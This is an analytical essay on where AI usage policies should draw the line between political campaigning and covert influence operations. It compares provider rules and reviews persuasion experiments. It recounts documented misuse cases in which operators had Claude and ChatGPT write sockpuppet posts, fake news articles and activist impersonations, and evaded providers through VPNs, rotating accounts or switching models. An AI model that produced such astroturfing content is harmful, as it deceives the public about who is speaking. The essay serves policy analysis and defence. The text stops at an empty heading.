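# Where AI usage policies should draw the line between political persuasion and influence operations

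## What AI providers can see and control

A provider is a company that offers access to an AI model and can restrict or close its users' accounts. Its usage policy is the published rules for what people may do with the model. These rules are hard to write for politics because ordinary campaigning and covert manipulation often use the same text.

Suppose a campaign worker asks a model for a short appeal against a rise in electricity prices, to be sent under the candidate's name. An agency asks for the same appeal, written as posts from fifty invented citizens. The arguments and many of the sentences can be identical. But people who read the candidate's letter know who is trying to persuade them, while people who read the posts think fifty strangers independently reached the same opinion.

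The agency's request closely resembles a real case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably in Kenya, who had the company's Claude models write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comment. Many of the tweets praised the country's energy minister for halting an electricity tariff rise. The user had already decided on the message, so Claude mainly added volume and a human-sounding tone. The same template, word for word, was also used for Kenyan retail brands.

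### From sponsor to audience

An attempt to change public opinion usually involves a chain of actors. A sponsor (a political party, company, state or rich individual) pays for or directs the work. An operator carries it out, and may be the sponsor's own staff or an influence-for-hire firm, which runs such operations for clients. The operator asks an AI model for text, images or code. The result reaches an audience through social media accounts, or sometimes websites and radio stations. The campaign worker's chain is short and the candidate's name is on the letter, while in the agency's chain each link can hide the one before it.

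In one case, Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news websites, with matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenting accounts, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Claude sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic still could not confirm which customers had commissioned the work.

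People inside the chain may also not know who they are working for. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America that used a self-styled research centre as a front. The centre's local employees apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing that they worked for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

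### What shows at each link

A provider has users' prompts and uploaded files, the model's outputs and some account data. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) says that providers see an operation midway, after the operators have acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they publish the finished product. Anthropic may likewise see an operation while the operators are still planning it and choosing targets, which a social media platform usually cannot.

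AI providers can see more than drafts of posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked for code to automate logins and manage accounts across several platforms, and who had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports. In the Latin American case, the Russian accounts mainly wrote reports to an unknown superior, and in most instances OpenAI did not see them create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A provider can therefore learn a good deal about an operation even when its model produced little of the public output.

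AI providers have a poor view of what happens to content after it leaves their platforms. Anthropic states that its visibility ends once an operation goes live, and that it then depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which declared any tie to Rybar. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The size of the account therefore probably mattered more than anything in the text. OpenAI could not establish how the tweets had reached those accounts.

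Who pays is harder still. Anthropic banned a user in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news in favour of the Awami League, a party then out of power, and found no proof that the party directed or funded the work. Account data can mislead, too, since operators in Russia and Iran reach the models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. (They are not always careful. The Iranian users in Anthropic's report hid their location and then repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation.)

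A social media platform sees nearly the opposite of what an AI provider sees. It knows which account posted, when someone created that account, roughly where its managers are and how many people saw the post. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a Facebook page that claimed an editorial address in Argentina, while Facebook's own settings showed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. But the platform doesn't see the prompt, so fifty posts from fifty accounts may look like the work of fifty people even when the provider received a single request for fifty voices. The platform and the provider may both be unable to see any payment for the posts.

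A provider can refuse a request, close an account and share what it has learned, but it cannot delete a post or stop an operator from using another company's model. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

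Closing an operation's AI accounts may sometimes also stop its posting on social media. In 2024 OpenAI cut off an operation that posted mainly about Azerbaijan and its neighbours, and the social media accounts it had identified then stopped posting throughout the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. This suggests the ban had an effect, though the operators may have had other reasons to stop, or other accounts. Companies can also share information to catch some of what each would miss alone. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan user after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender in Kenya.

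### What counts as an influence operation

Several terms for political messaging overlap and are easily confused. Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do, and it makes up most of an honest campaign. Propaganda is systematic, one-sided persuasion on behalf of a cause or a power, and it can be accurate and openly attributed. Disinformation usually means false or misleading information used deliberately to deceive or manipulate, which is how The Cipher Brief's *Disinformation 101* defines it. Astroturfing means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. A sockpuppet is an account under a false identity that hides who controls it. The agency with its fifty citizens is astroturfing with sockpuppets, even if everything it says about electricity prices is true.

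Providers use "influence operation" for the covert kind of activity, but the two companies that publish most of the cases here define it differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or change a political outcome "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". The wording has barely changed since OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). Anthropic's September 2026 definition covers efforts to manipulate the information environment "with the intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence" what people perceive, believe or do, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination".

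Both definitions depend on what the operator is trying to do, which a provider has to infer. Neither requires a false claim, a foreign sponsor or a large audience. The important difference is that OpenAI's definition of a covert influence operation requires hiding one's identity or intentions. Anthropic says only that influence operations "typically" involve hiding, so an intention to distort could be enough on its own.

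State media may fit Anthropic's definition of an influence operation without clearly fitting OpenAI's. Anthropic's influence cases include an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet who used Claude to write tickers, captions and voiceover scripts for broadcast. Viewers of a state channel can find out who owns it. Anthropic did report concealment in this group of cases, because the users tried to hide who they were and some of them passed Russian claims through a chain of outlets to make the claims look independently confirmed. Without that concealment, the open broadcast would still fit Anthropic's definition if its purpose was to distort. It would fit OpenAI's only through the word "intentions", which could cover most campaigns, since few campaigners announce everything they intend.

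Anthropic's definition also lists coordination among the things an operator might conceal. Fifty real party members who post the party's text under their own names haven't hidden anyone's identity, but they may have hidden that they are acting together. On a strict reading, only Anthropic's definition mentions hidden coordination.

Some researchers use "influence operation" without implying wrongdoing. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) defines it as any organised attempt to move an audience towards an aim, which includes both a fast-food billboard and a polio vaccination drive. Under the paper's test, an operation is acceptable only if its origin is open, its content is sound and its call to action is peaceful. The candidate's signed letter would fail if its figures were false. This standard is stricter than either company's definition, and anyone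 applying it would have to judge whether political claims are true.

### Actor, behaviour, content

Investigators commonly sort the evidence into the three categories in Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign. Behaviour covers the techniques that make the campaign look bigger or more popular than it is, from automated accounts to paid engagement. François says these techniques are meant to give a few people the apparent impact of many. Content is what the messages contain. François observed that American public debate had focused on actors, governments on content and technology companies on behaviour.

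The content, behaviour and actor in an influence operation come to light at different times. On September 11, 2014, a number of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax. It became clear only later that the accounts were working together to simulate a local panic. Years after that, the platforms and the US government confirmed that the actor was the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in Saint Petersburg. Anyone can read a post, but detecting coordinated behaviour requires comparing many accounts, and the actor may never be identified with certainty.

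Platforms have tended to base their rules on behaviour. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in 2019, it said it did so because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts, not because of what they had posted. AI companies have since adopted Facebook's term for this offence, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour".

OpenAI adapted the framework in 2024 by replacing "content" with "completions", meaning the model's outputs. The change is sensible, but those outputs can be a small part of a campaign. A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted an "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts in Israel. ChatGPT wrote social media posts for it, but 34 of the 36 institute articles that OpenAI sampled were copies of other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. OpenAI therefore reported the AI and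 non-AI activity separately. Alexandre Alaphilippe proposed extending the framework with a "D" for distribution, as Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation* notes, and *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect.

In these terms, the campaign worker and the agency ask for the same content but differ in behaviour. The same actor may be behind both, because the candidate could be the agency's client.

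### How far an operation spreads

Both companies rate the reach of operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* describes it. Anthropic rated the Kenyan and LKM cases below, and OpenAI rated the others.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
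| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | LKM's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute (low end) |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Comments and articles defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina (low end) |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | The Russian front research centre in Latin America |
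| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of the cases described here |

The scale is attractive because an analyst can apply it to public evidence without measuring whether anyone's behaviour changed. This is also a weakness, because an operation can rank high while drawing little response. The Argentine operation reached Category Four because some regional news sites ran its articles, though its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. Companies also apply the categories with some freedom. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake news in Category Three because it appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that carried it. That sounds closer to Category Two as Brookings words it.

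*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that some operations do not need a large audience, and it proposes a replacement for the existing rating scale. One network in Anthropic's report, which the company linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude imitate a real activist in live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who were unaware of this as far as Anthropic knows. The network also built profiles of people inside Iran, sorted by arrest history and other details. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, but that low rating tells us little about what the deception could do to the people it affected.

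Policy writers have to decide which of these features should make a political use a violation. Reach is a poor candidate because the material usually has none when the request is made, and an honest campaign also wants as much reach as it can get. The sponsor's identity matters a great deal to voters, but it is the feature a provider is least likely to know. Content does not distinguish the campaign worker from the agency, but behaviour does if the agency admits in its prompt that the fifty citizens are invented. The agency could instead ask for fifty versions of an appeal in different styles, which an honest campaign might also request to find out which works best. Some providers respond by forbidding campaign material at scale, whoever asks for it, while others forbid only the deception.

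## Choosing between a ban on campaigning and a ban on deception

A subject-based rule forbids a kind of political activity, such as campaigning or lobbying, whether or not it deceives anyone. A conduct-based rule forbids a way of acting, such as posting as fifty invented citizens, whatever the political subject. The companies that ban campaigning also ban deception. A policy writer will almost certainly want some ban on deception too, so the choice is whether to ban honest campaigning as well. OpenAI bans honest campaigning, and Anthropic did until September 2025.

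### OpenAI's ban

The single-line political clause in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbids "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. The clause's wording matches OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025). A separate line forbids deceit, spam and impersonation.

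Read literally, the clause would stop a campaign from using ChatGPT to plan a bus tour. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* narrows it by defining political campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging", which means mass-produced or mass-distributed content that supports or opposes a candidate, party or ballot measure, even implicitly. The ban applies to every user, whether an official campaign or a supporter acting alone.

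Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for internal memos, research summaries, event logistics, code and data analysis. They may also use it to draft speeches, scripts and talking points, as long as a person delivers them. They may not use it to write campaign emails, texts, robocalls, posts or comments, to run a chatbot that talks to voters, or to decide which voter should receive which message.

How a message is delivered therefore matters more than its wording. A campaign worker is allowed to ask for a speech against higher electricity prices for the candidate to read out, but not for an email to supporters with the same wording. The speech may well reach more people than the email if a television channel carries it.

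OpenAI forbids individualised or segmented campaign messages (one version for pensioners and another for students, for example) even when a person checks them before they go out. But its usage policy allows automated decisions about jobs, housing or credit if a human reviews them. This suggests that OpenAI worries more about the volume and tailoring of campaign messages than about mistakes in them.

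OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists translation among the campaign work it permits, but the help page forbids any workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content". A volunteer's request to translate a leaflet into Spanish for ten thousand households is hard to classify because it could fall under either rule.

Lobbying is a bigger gap. OpenAI bans it without defining it, although it promises in the help page's introduction to explain which lobbying activities are off limits. A citizen who asks for help with a letter to a member of parliament is lobbying in the ordinary sense. OpenAI presumably doesn't want to stop that citizen, but the published text doesn't distinguish the letter from a trade association's campaign.

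OpenAI says its limits are meant to give "the public, civil society, and governments more time to adapt to AI". In its election post, it adds that the ban will continue while campaigns, companies and policymakers develop norms for AI in politics, and that ChatGPT will carry no political advertising during this election cycle. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary rule, since a provider can lift a ban later but can't undo an election. But OpenAI already had a ban on building products for campaigning or lobbying in March 2023, and it gives neither a date nor a test for when society will have adapted, so the same argument could justify the ban indefinitely.

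OpenAI also supports a narrower, conduct-based rule for everyone else. In the same post, it endorses the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US Senate bill that would forbid knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. A company can, without contradiction, be more cautious with its own product than it thinks the law should be with everyone, but the endorsement indicates that OpenAI can describe the harm without banning campaigning.

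### How Anthropic gave up its ban

Anthropic at first restricted political campaigning only by businesses. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 15, 2023, barred them from using its products for targeted election campaigns, political advocacy or lobbying. Individuals could advocate what they liked, but nobody could run disinformation campaigns or engage in coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

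The next version was much broader. From June 6, 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade all users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". On its face, this covered a student's opinion piece about rent control. OpenAI had left lobbying undefined, but Anthropic defined it as actively trying to influence the decisions of officials, legislators or regulators, including through campaigns to sway the public on specific legislation.

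Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published in August, announced that the company would drop its broad ban after two years. The update explains that the ban, which Anthropic had originally justified much as OpenAI justified its own, had seemed right given the unknown risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes. Anthropic still took those risks seriously, but users had reported that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 15, 2025, Anthropic prohibited only uses that deceived people, disrupted democratic processes or involved voter and campaign targeting.

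Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* goes further in both directions. ConductAtlas, an archive of changes to company policies, captured it on October 21, 2026, with an effective date of November 12. The policy now has a section on deceptive campaigns, which bars users from creating fake personas, accounts, news outlets or organisations to mislead people about who is speaking or how many people hold a view. Users also may not misrepresent or intentionally conceal who sponsors content meant to influence the public or officials, or build or sell tools for deceptive campaigns.

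One clause in Anthropic's policy covers a newer tactic, planting material where search engines and AI systems will find it. Anthropic forbids this when the content misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence. For example, someone might set up twenty websites that pose as unrelated sources and confirm the same false story, so that a chatbot later repeats it as well supported. A campaign can still publish openly in the hope that chatbots will quote it.

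The policy no longer bans voter targeting or lobbying as such, and it gives no reason for either change. Other clauses would still prohibit some targeting. Users may not break privacy laws, track people's online activity without consent, use biometric data to infer political opinions, or score people on their social behaviour without telling them. But the policy now appears to let a campaign that lawfully holds a voter list ask Claude for one letter to pensioners and another to students, a practice OpenAI forbids.

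Anthropic's position on candidate chatbots has also changed. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (Anthropic, 2024) said that even candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that pretended to be them. The current policy forbids content and systems that *falsely* appear to come from a candidate, and requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A candidate's own chatbot, labelled as AI, would seem to satisfy both conditions.

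Anthropic's rules cover content as well as conduct. Users may not generate or spread "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including information about candidates, parties and policies. The clause doesn't require that the user know the claim is false. A campaign that openly signs a letter containing a wrong figure about electricity prices could violate it, and to find out, Anthropic would have to judge whether the figure is accurate.

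### What other companies forbid

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule on campaigning, targeting or lobbying. The text dates from December 17, 2024, and ConductAtlas found it still in place in October 2026. Google forbids impersonating a person without disclosure, making misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, and passing off AI content as solely human work. Each clause ends with "in order to deceive", so a mistake is not a violation. Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

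xAI, which now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, has no political clause either. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, bans deceptive impersonation, fake accounts, and fabricated identities or endorsements. The earlier xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) had no political clause, but asked users not to mislead people about the nature and source of what the model produced.

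Meta forbids users of its Llama models to promote disinformation, impersonate someone without consent or legal right, present AI output as human work, or create fake online engagement. The clauses are the same for Llama 3 and Llama 4, though the Llama 4 text comes from a copy kept by ScanCode LicenseDB. Llama is an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. When they do, Meta has no account to close and receives no prompts, so it depends on its licence and on whatever refusals it has trained into the model. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers use human feedback to make their models less likely to produce output that would break their acceptable use policies.

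Meta also sells advertising, so it can set rules for ads too. In certain cases, it requires advertisers to disclose that they used AI to create or edit political ads. It also adds information to ads when it detects that they came from other companies' AI tools (Meta, 2026). This allows honest AI-assisted campaigning with a label.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has a stricter policy than OpenAI. ConductAtlas quotes its rule against generating images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election". The rule has no exception for small numbers of images or for images that a person will present.

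A dash in the table below means that the rules described above contain no specific clause. Every company except Midjourney also bans spam, and that ban could apply to bulk political messages of any kind.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI | Meta (Llama) | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text | November 2026 | November 2026 | December 2024 | August 2026 | Llama 3 and 4 | Undated |
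| Mass campaign text | Banned | Allowed, but automated messages must not hide that they are artificial | – | – | – | Campaign images banned |
| Voter targeting | Banned | No specific ban since November 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Lobbying | Banned, not defined | Allowed if the sponsor is not hidden | – | – | – | – |
| Fake personas | Banned | Banned | Impersonation banned if meant to deceive | Fake accounts and identities banned | Impersonation and fake engagement banned | – |
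| Hidden sponsors | Astroturfing banned | Banned explicitly | Only under the general ban on deception | Fabricated endorsements banned | – | – |
| False political claims | Only as deceit or election interference | Banned | Banned if about democratic processes and meant to deceive | Material misrepresentation banned | Disinformation banned | Misinformation in images banned |

The companies agree most about fake identities and least about honest campaigning. Only Anthropic names hidden sponsorship, although OpenAI's own definition of a covert influence operation centers on concealing who is behind a message. OpenAI's bans on deceit and astroturfing would cover much of it, but a real, well-known commentator who takes undisclosed money is not clearly doing either of the things listed on the help page.

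### The FiscalNote pitch

On April 19, 2023, the Washington company FiscalNote (2023) announced that it was adding ChatGPT to VoterVoice, its platform for advocacy campaigns. Well-funded interest groups use VoterVoice to send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. Semafor reported that FiscalNote's press release promised higher productivity in "the multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". OpenAI told FiscalNote that it couldn't advertise ChatGPT for politics. Those lines were then removed from the release, and an editor's note said that ChatGPT was only for "grassroots advocacy campaigns".

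FiscalNote said it had never intended to break the rules. OpenAI didn't object to another FiscalNote product, SmartCheck, which used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on the subject lines and links in their campaign emails. The distinction between the products is hard to defend on substance, because better subject lines also help a group influence legislators. The word "grassroots" doesn't help, since it describes how a campaign looks, and a well-funded client can arrange that.

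A conduct-based rule would have depended on what the legislators would believe, whether or not the work was called "lobbying". If real members of a trade association agree to send a message that names the association, nobody is concealing who is behind it. If the association invents the constituents or conceals that it is paying, the messages are deceptive. This rule divides the cases better, but applying it would have required facts about VoterVoice's clients that no press release contains.

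Even then, some cases would be hard to classify. Suppose a thousand real constituents each press a button to send their legislator a letter that an AI model wrote for them. They agree with every word, but the legislator may think they wrote the letters themselves. Anthropic now forbids automated messages to officials at scale "that conceal their artificial origin". Whether these letters break that rule depends on whether "automated" refers to the writing or the sending, which the policy leaves unclear. People have long signed form letters, so it would be strange to treat the AI-written version as a serious deception. But a thousand *different* AI-written letters would give a much stronger impression of independent effort than a thousand copies of one.

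Semafor also reported that OpenAI was building a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag requests for large volumes of text that seemed related to elections or lobbying. A subject-based rule is attractive in practice because software like this can estimate the subject and count the messages without knowing anything about the client.

### Dean.Bot

In January 2024, OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the voice of Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. Delphi had built the chatbot, Dean.Bot, for We Deserve Better, a super PAC that supported Phillips. (A super PAC is a US political group that may spend unlimited sums to support a candidate but may not coordinate that spending with the campaign.) Spectrum News (2024) called the suspension the first known case of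 OpenAI restricting the use of AI in a political campaign.

Dean.Bot's website disclosed that the bot was "an AI voice bot of Congressman Dean Phillips", warned that it could get things wrong, and carried a disclaimer that it was not the real Phillips. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* also reports the disclaimer. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* adds that voters had to consent before using the bot.

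OpenAI based the suspension on political campaigning and on impersonating a person without consent. It could establish the campaigning without further inquiry, because a group that existed to elect Phillips had offered voters a chatbot. OpenAI would reach the same result today because it explicitly forbids public-facing campaign chatbots.

Consent was a more awkward issue. Delphi's founder said the start-up had not understood that the super PAC had not sought, and could not seek, the candidate's permission. *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* (2024) points out that the super PAC had to either admit that Phillips had not approved the bot or suggest that he might have broken campaign finance rules.

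A conduct-based rule that prohibited only deception would probably have allowed Dean.Bot. Google's current clause against impersonation applies when there is no explicit disclosure and the aim is to deceive, but Dean.Bot was disclosed and was not meant to deceive. SpaceXSI forbids *deceptive* impersonation. Anthropic's current policy also leans toward allowing the bot, but less clearly, because it forbids systems that falsely appear to speak on a candidate's behalf, including through fabricated statements. A voter who knows that the voice is artificial may still believe that it is describing Phillips's own position, and according to the website, the bot might make statements that "shouldn't be said". The introduction quoted by reporters also says "we've made" the bot without naming the super PAC, so a strict reviewer would have wanted to know whether the site named its sponsor elsewhere.

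Under Meta's Llama rules the answer would more likely have been no, because they require consent or a legal right for impersonation whether or not anyone is fooled. A clear label is mostly sufficient if the rule is meant to protect voters from false beliefs, but not if it is meant to protect Phillips's control over his own voice. Some researchers warned at the time, however, that such bots could mislead people despite disclaimers.

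The episode illustrates two drawbacks of the ban. First, the rule pushed a determined client towards another model. Before the suspension, when a newspaper asked about OpenAI's prohibitions, one of the super PAC's founders told Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. The new version stayed online until OpenAI suspended Delphi and Delphi disabled it. Second, enforcement led Delphi to ban all political organisations and individuals from its platform, including those with no wish to imitate anyone.

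### What a ban on campaigning adds

The best argument for banning campaigning is that a provider can enforce the ban without knowing the user's purpose. If someone requests fifty versions of an appeal, the provider can recognize mass campaign text from the subject and volume, even when it can't tell what the versions are for.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 customers request such appeals and ten of them plan to post the results from sockpuppets. A perfectly enforced ban on mass campaign text would stop all ten but also turn away the 990 honest customers. A ban on deception would stop only the operators who give themselves away, say four. The wider ban would therefore prevent six more deceptions, and it would refuse 165 honest requests for each of those six. If three of the six operators moved to another company's model, the figure would rise to 330. Honest customers could move too,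 which would make each refusal less harmful.

Those refusals would not appear as errors in the provider's records. A false positive is a legitimate user or request that the provider wrongly treats as a violation, but under a ban on campaigning the honest customer has broken the rule. Enforcement can therefore look very accurate while the rule blocks a lot of harmless speech. Auditors should count honest campaign requests separately, whether or not the policy allows them.

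The extra protection is also limited to elections. OpenAI's definition of campaigning covers candidates, parties and ballot measures, but many influence operations promote something else. The Kenyan tweets that praised an energy minister over electricity tariffs named no candidate for election, and the Russian campaign for the "International Burke Institute" promoted a supposed research body. A ban on campaigning would have been hard to apply to either, but a ban on deception plainly covers both. A provider could extend the campaigning ban to all political issues, as Anthropic did in 2024, but that would also restrict the student with views on rent control.

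Supporters of a ban on campaigning have one argument that doesn't depend on hidden deception: honest AI-written messages might be so persuasive, or so cheap to tailor, that they distort elections even when everyone knows who sent them. This claim needs evidence from persuasion experiments. If it is wrong, most of the case for banning honest campaigning rests on catching deceivers whom a ban on deception alone would miss.

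### Does it treat all sides alike?

A ban on campaigning looks fair because it applies to every party and doesn't require anyone to judge whose claims are true. This is a serious advantage for a company that politicians already suspect of bias. Under Anthropic's clause on false political information, by contrast, an employee or a model may have to decide whether a party's description of its opponent's tax plan is misleading. Two careful people could disagree about that more because of their politics than because of the facts.

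But the subject is not always obvious either. OpenAI's ban covers implied advocacy, so someone has to decide whether a message attacking high electricity prices, sent a month before an election, is also an attack on the governing party. Midjourney forbids images made "to try to influence" an election, so it has to judge intent, which a subject-based rule was supposed to avoid. A ban on campaigning reduces how many political judgements a provider makes, but some of those that remain are just as contentious.

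Another argument against a ban on campaigning is that it mostly restricts people who can afford nothing better than a chatbot subscription. An established candidate may have paid writers, a mailing list and a press office, so a challenger with three volunteers has more to gain from a model that can draft the week's emails. The well-funded campaign can also pay a consultant to set up an open-weight model, which it can use without an account that a provider could suspend.

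There is a respectable argument that a ban on campaigning would help the side with fewer resources. Semafor cites Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who expect AI in lobbying to "probably make the already influential and powerful even more so". A model can write a million tailored letters, but the sender still needs the addresses, data about the recipients and the money to reach them. If those are scarce, the side that already has them gains the most from AI-written text, and a ban narrows the gap.

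Which effect is larger probably depends on the activity. Using AI to draft a newsletter provides labour that a poor campaign lacks. Using it to decide which of two million voters should get which message makes a rich campaign's data more valuable. A provider mainly concerned about fairness to challengers could therefore allow the newsletter and restrict the targeting. This was roughly Anthropic's position between September 2025 and November 2026. OpenAI currently restricts both activities, and Anthropic restricts neither.

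### What a ban on deception requires a provider to know

Conduct-based rules target what people object to in an influence operation. They allow a candidate's signed letter, and the same rule covers both a state agency and a local party. Their weakness is that the provider often can't see the fact that determines whether someone has broken them.

Hidden sponsorship is the clearest example of deception that is hard for an AI provider to detect. A draft article doesn't show whether the sponsor will be disclosed, because the client may add or remove the sponsor's name before publication. Unless the user asks for help hiding the sponsor or uploads a contract that reveals the concealment, the provider learns of it only if a journalist or another company discovers it later.

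The words "in order to deceive" in Google's policy add another difficulty. They rightly protect a person who repeats a wrong polling date by mistake, but they also give an operator an easy excuse. A provider can rarely infer intent from a single prompt, though it can from a pattern, such as instructions to vary the style so that readers won't notice a common author.

Other kinds of deceptive conduct are easier to see. A developer who builds a public chatbot on a provider's model normally writes standing instructions for it, and the provider can see if they tell the chatbot to claim to be human. The provider can also infer a good deal about the purpose of code that creates hundreds of social media accounts. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids customers from using AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to manipulate online polls, produce artificial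 likes and comments, or automate influence operations. The agent has to perform many of these steps itself, so the provider may see the deceptive actions as well as the accompanying text.

A provider can get much of the benefit of conduct-based rules by describing visible acts instead of states of mind. "Do not ask the model to write as several invented people who support the same cause" is easier to apply than "do not mislead the public about support for a cause". The first rule would also sometimes block novelists, which is why Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed fiction, parody and satire from its ban on impersonation.

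A provider that accepts this and still wants to ban honest mass campaigning should be able to say which deceptions the extra rule stops, or what harm honest messages do. If its reason is that society needs time, it should also publish its conditions for lifting the ban, such as working disclosure rules on the main social media platforms. Anthropic reconsidered its ban after users complained. Customers and auditors can't tell what would lead OpenAI to reconsider its own.

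## Whether persuasive power alone justifies limits

The argument that AI is too persuasive even for honest campaigning combines three claims: that AI persuades well in conversation, makes targeting more effective, and makes mass messaging cheap. These claims support different rules. The claim about conversation is a reason to restrict campaign chatbots, but not to stop a campaign from sending the same letter to two million people.

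### Persuasion in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the biggest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* later published. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 percentage points toward the model's position.

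Suppose the position is that the government should cap electricity prices, and the control group's average rating is 50. An effect of nine points means that the people who chatted with the model average 59. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so the effect doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 29 still opposes the cap.

The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the chats' effect remained.

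Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates as well as policies in a December 2025 *Nature* study. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Trump (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). About a third of the effect remained after a month. The chats seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. Effects were larger, around ten points, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections.

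Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they say shifts vote choices by less than one point. The comparison is uneven because it is much easier to get people to rate a candidate more warmly than to win their votes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots and real campaign ads in the same survey and found them about equally persuasive. They used a Claude model from early 2025, but later models may well be more persuasive.

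Newer models do better than trained people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for persuading people, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Its advantage seems to come from speed. When the researchers limited the models to about 55 words per message and made them wait around 90 seconds before replying, the models only tied with debaters who had practised against AI. These limits also reduced the number of checkable claims the models made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

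Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Outside the survey

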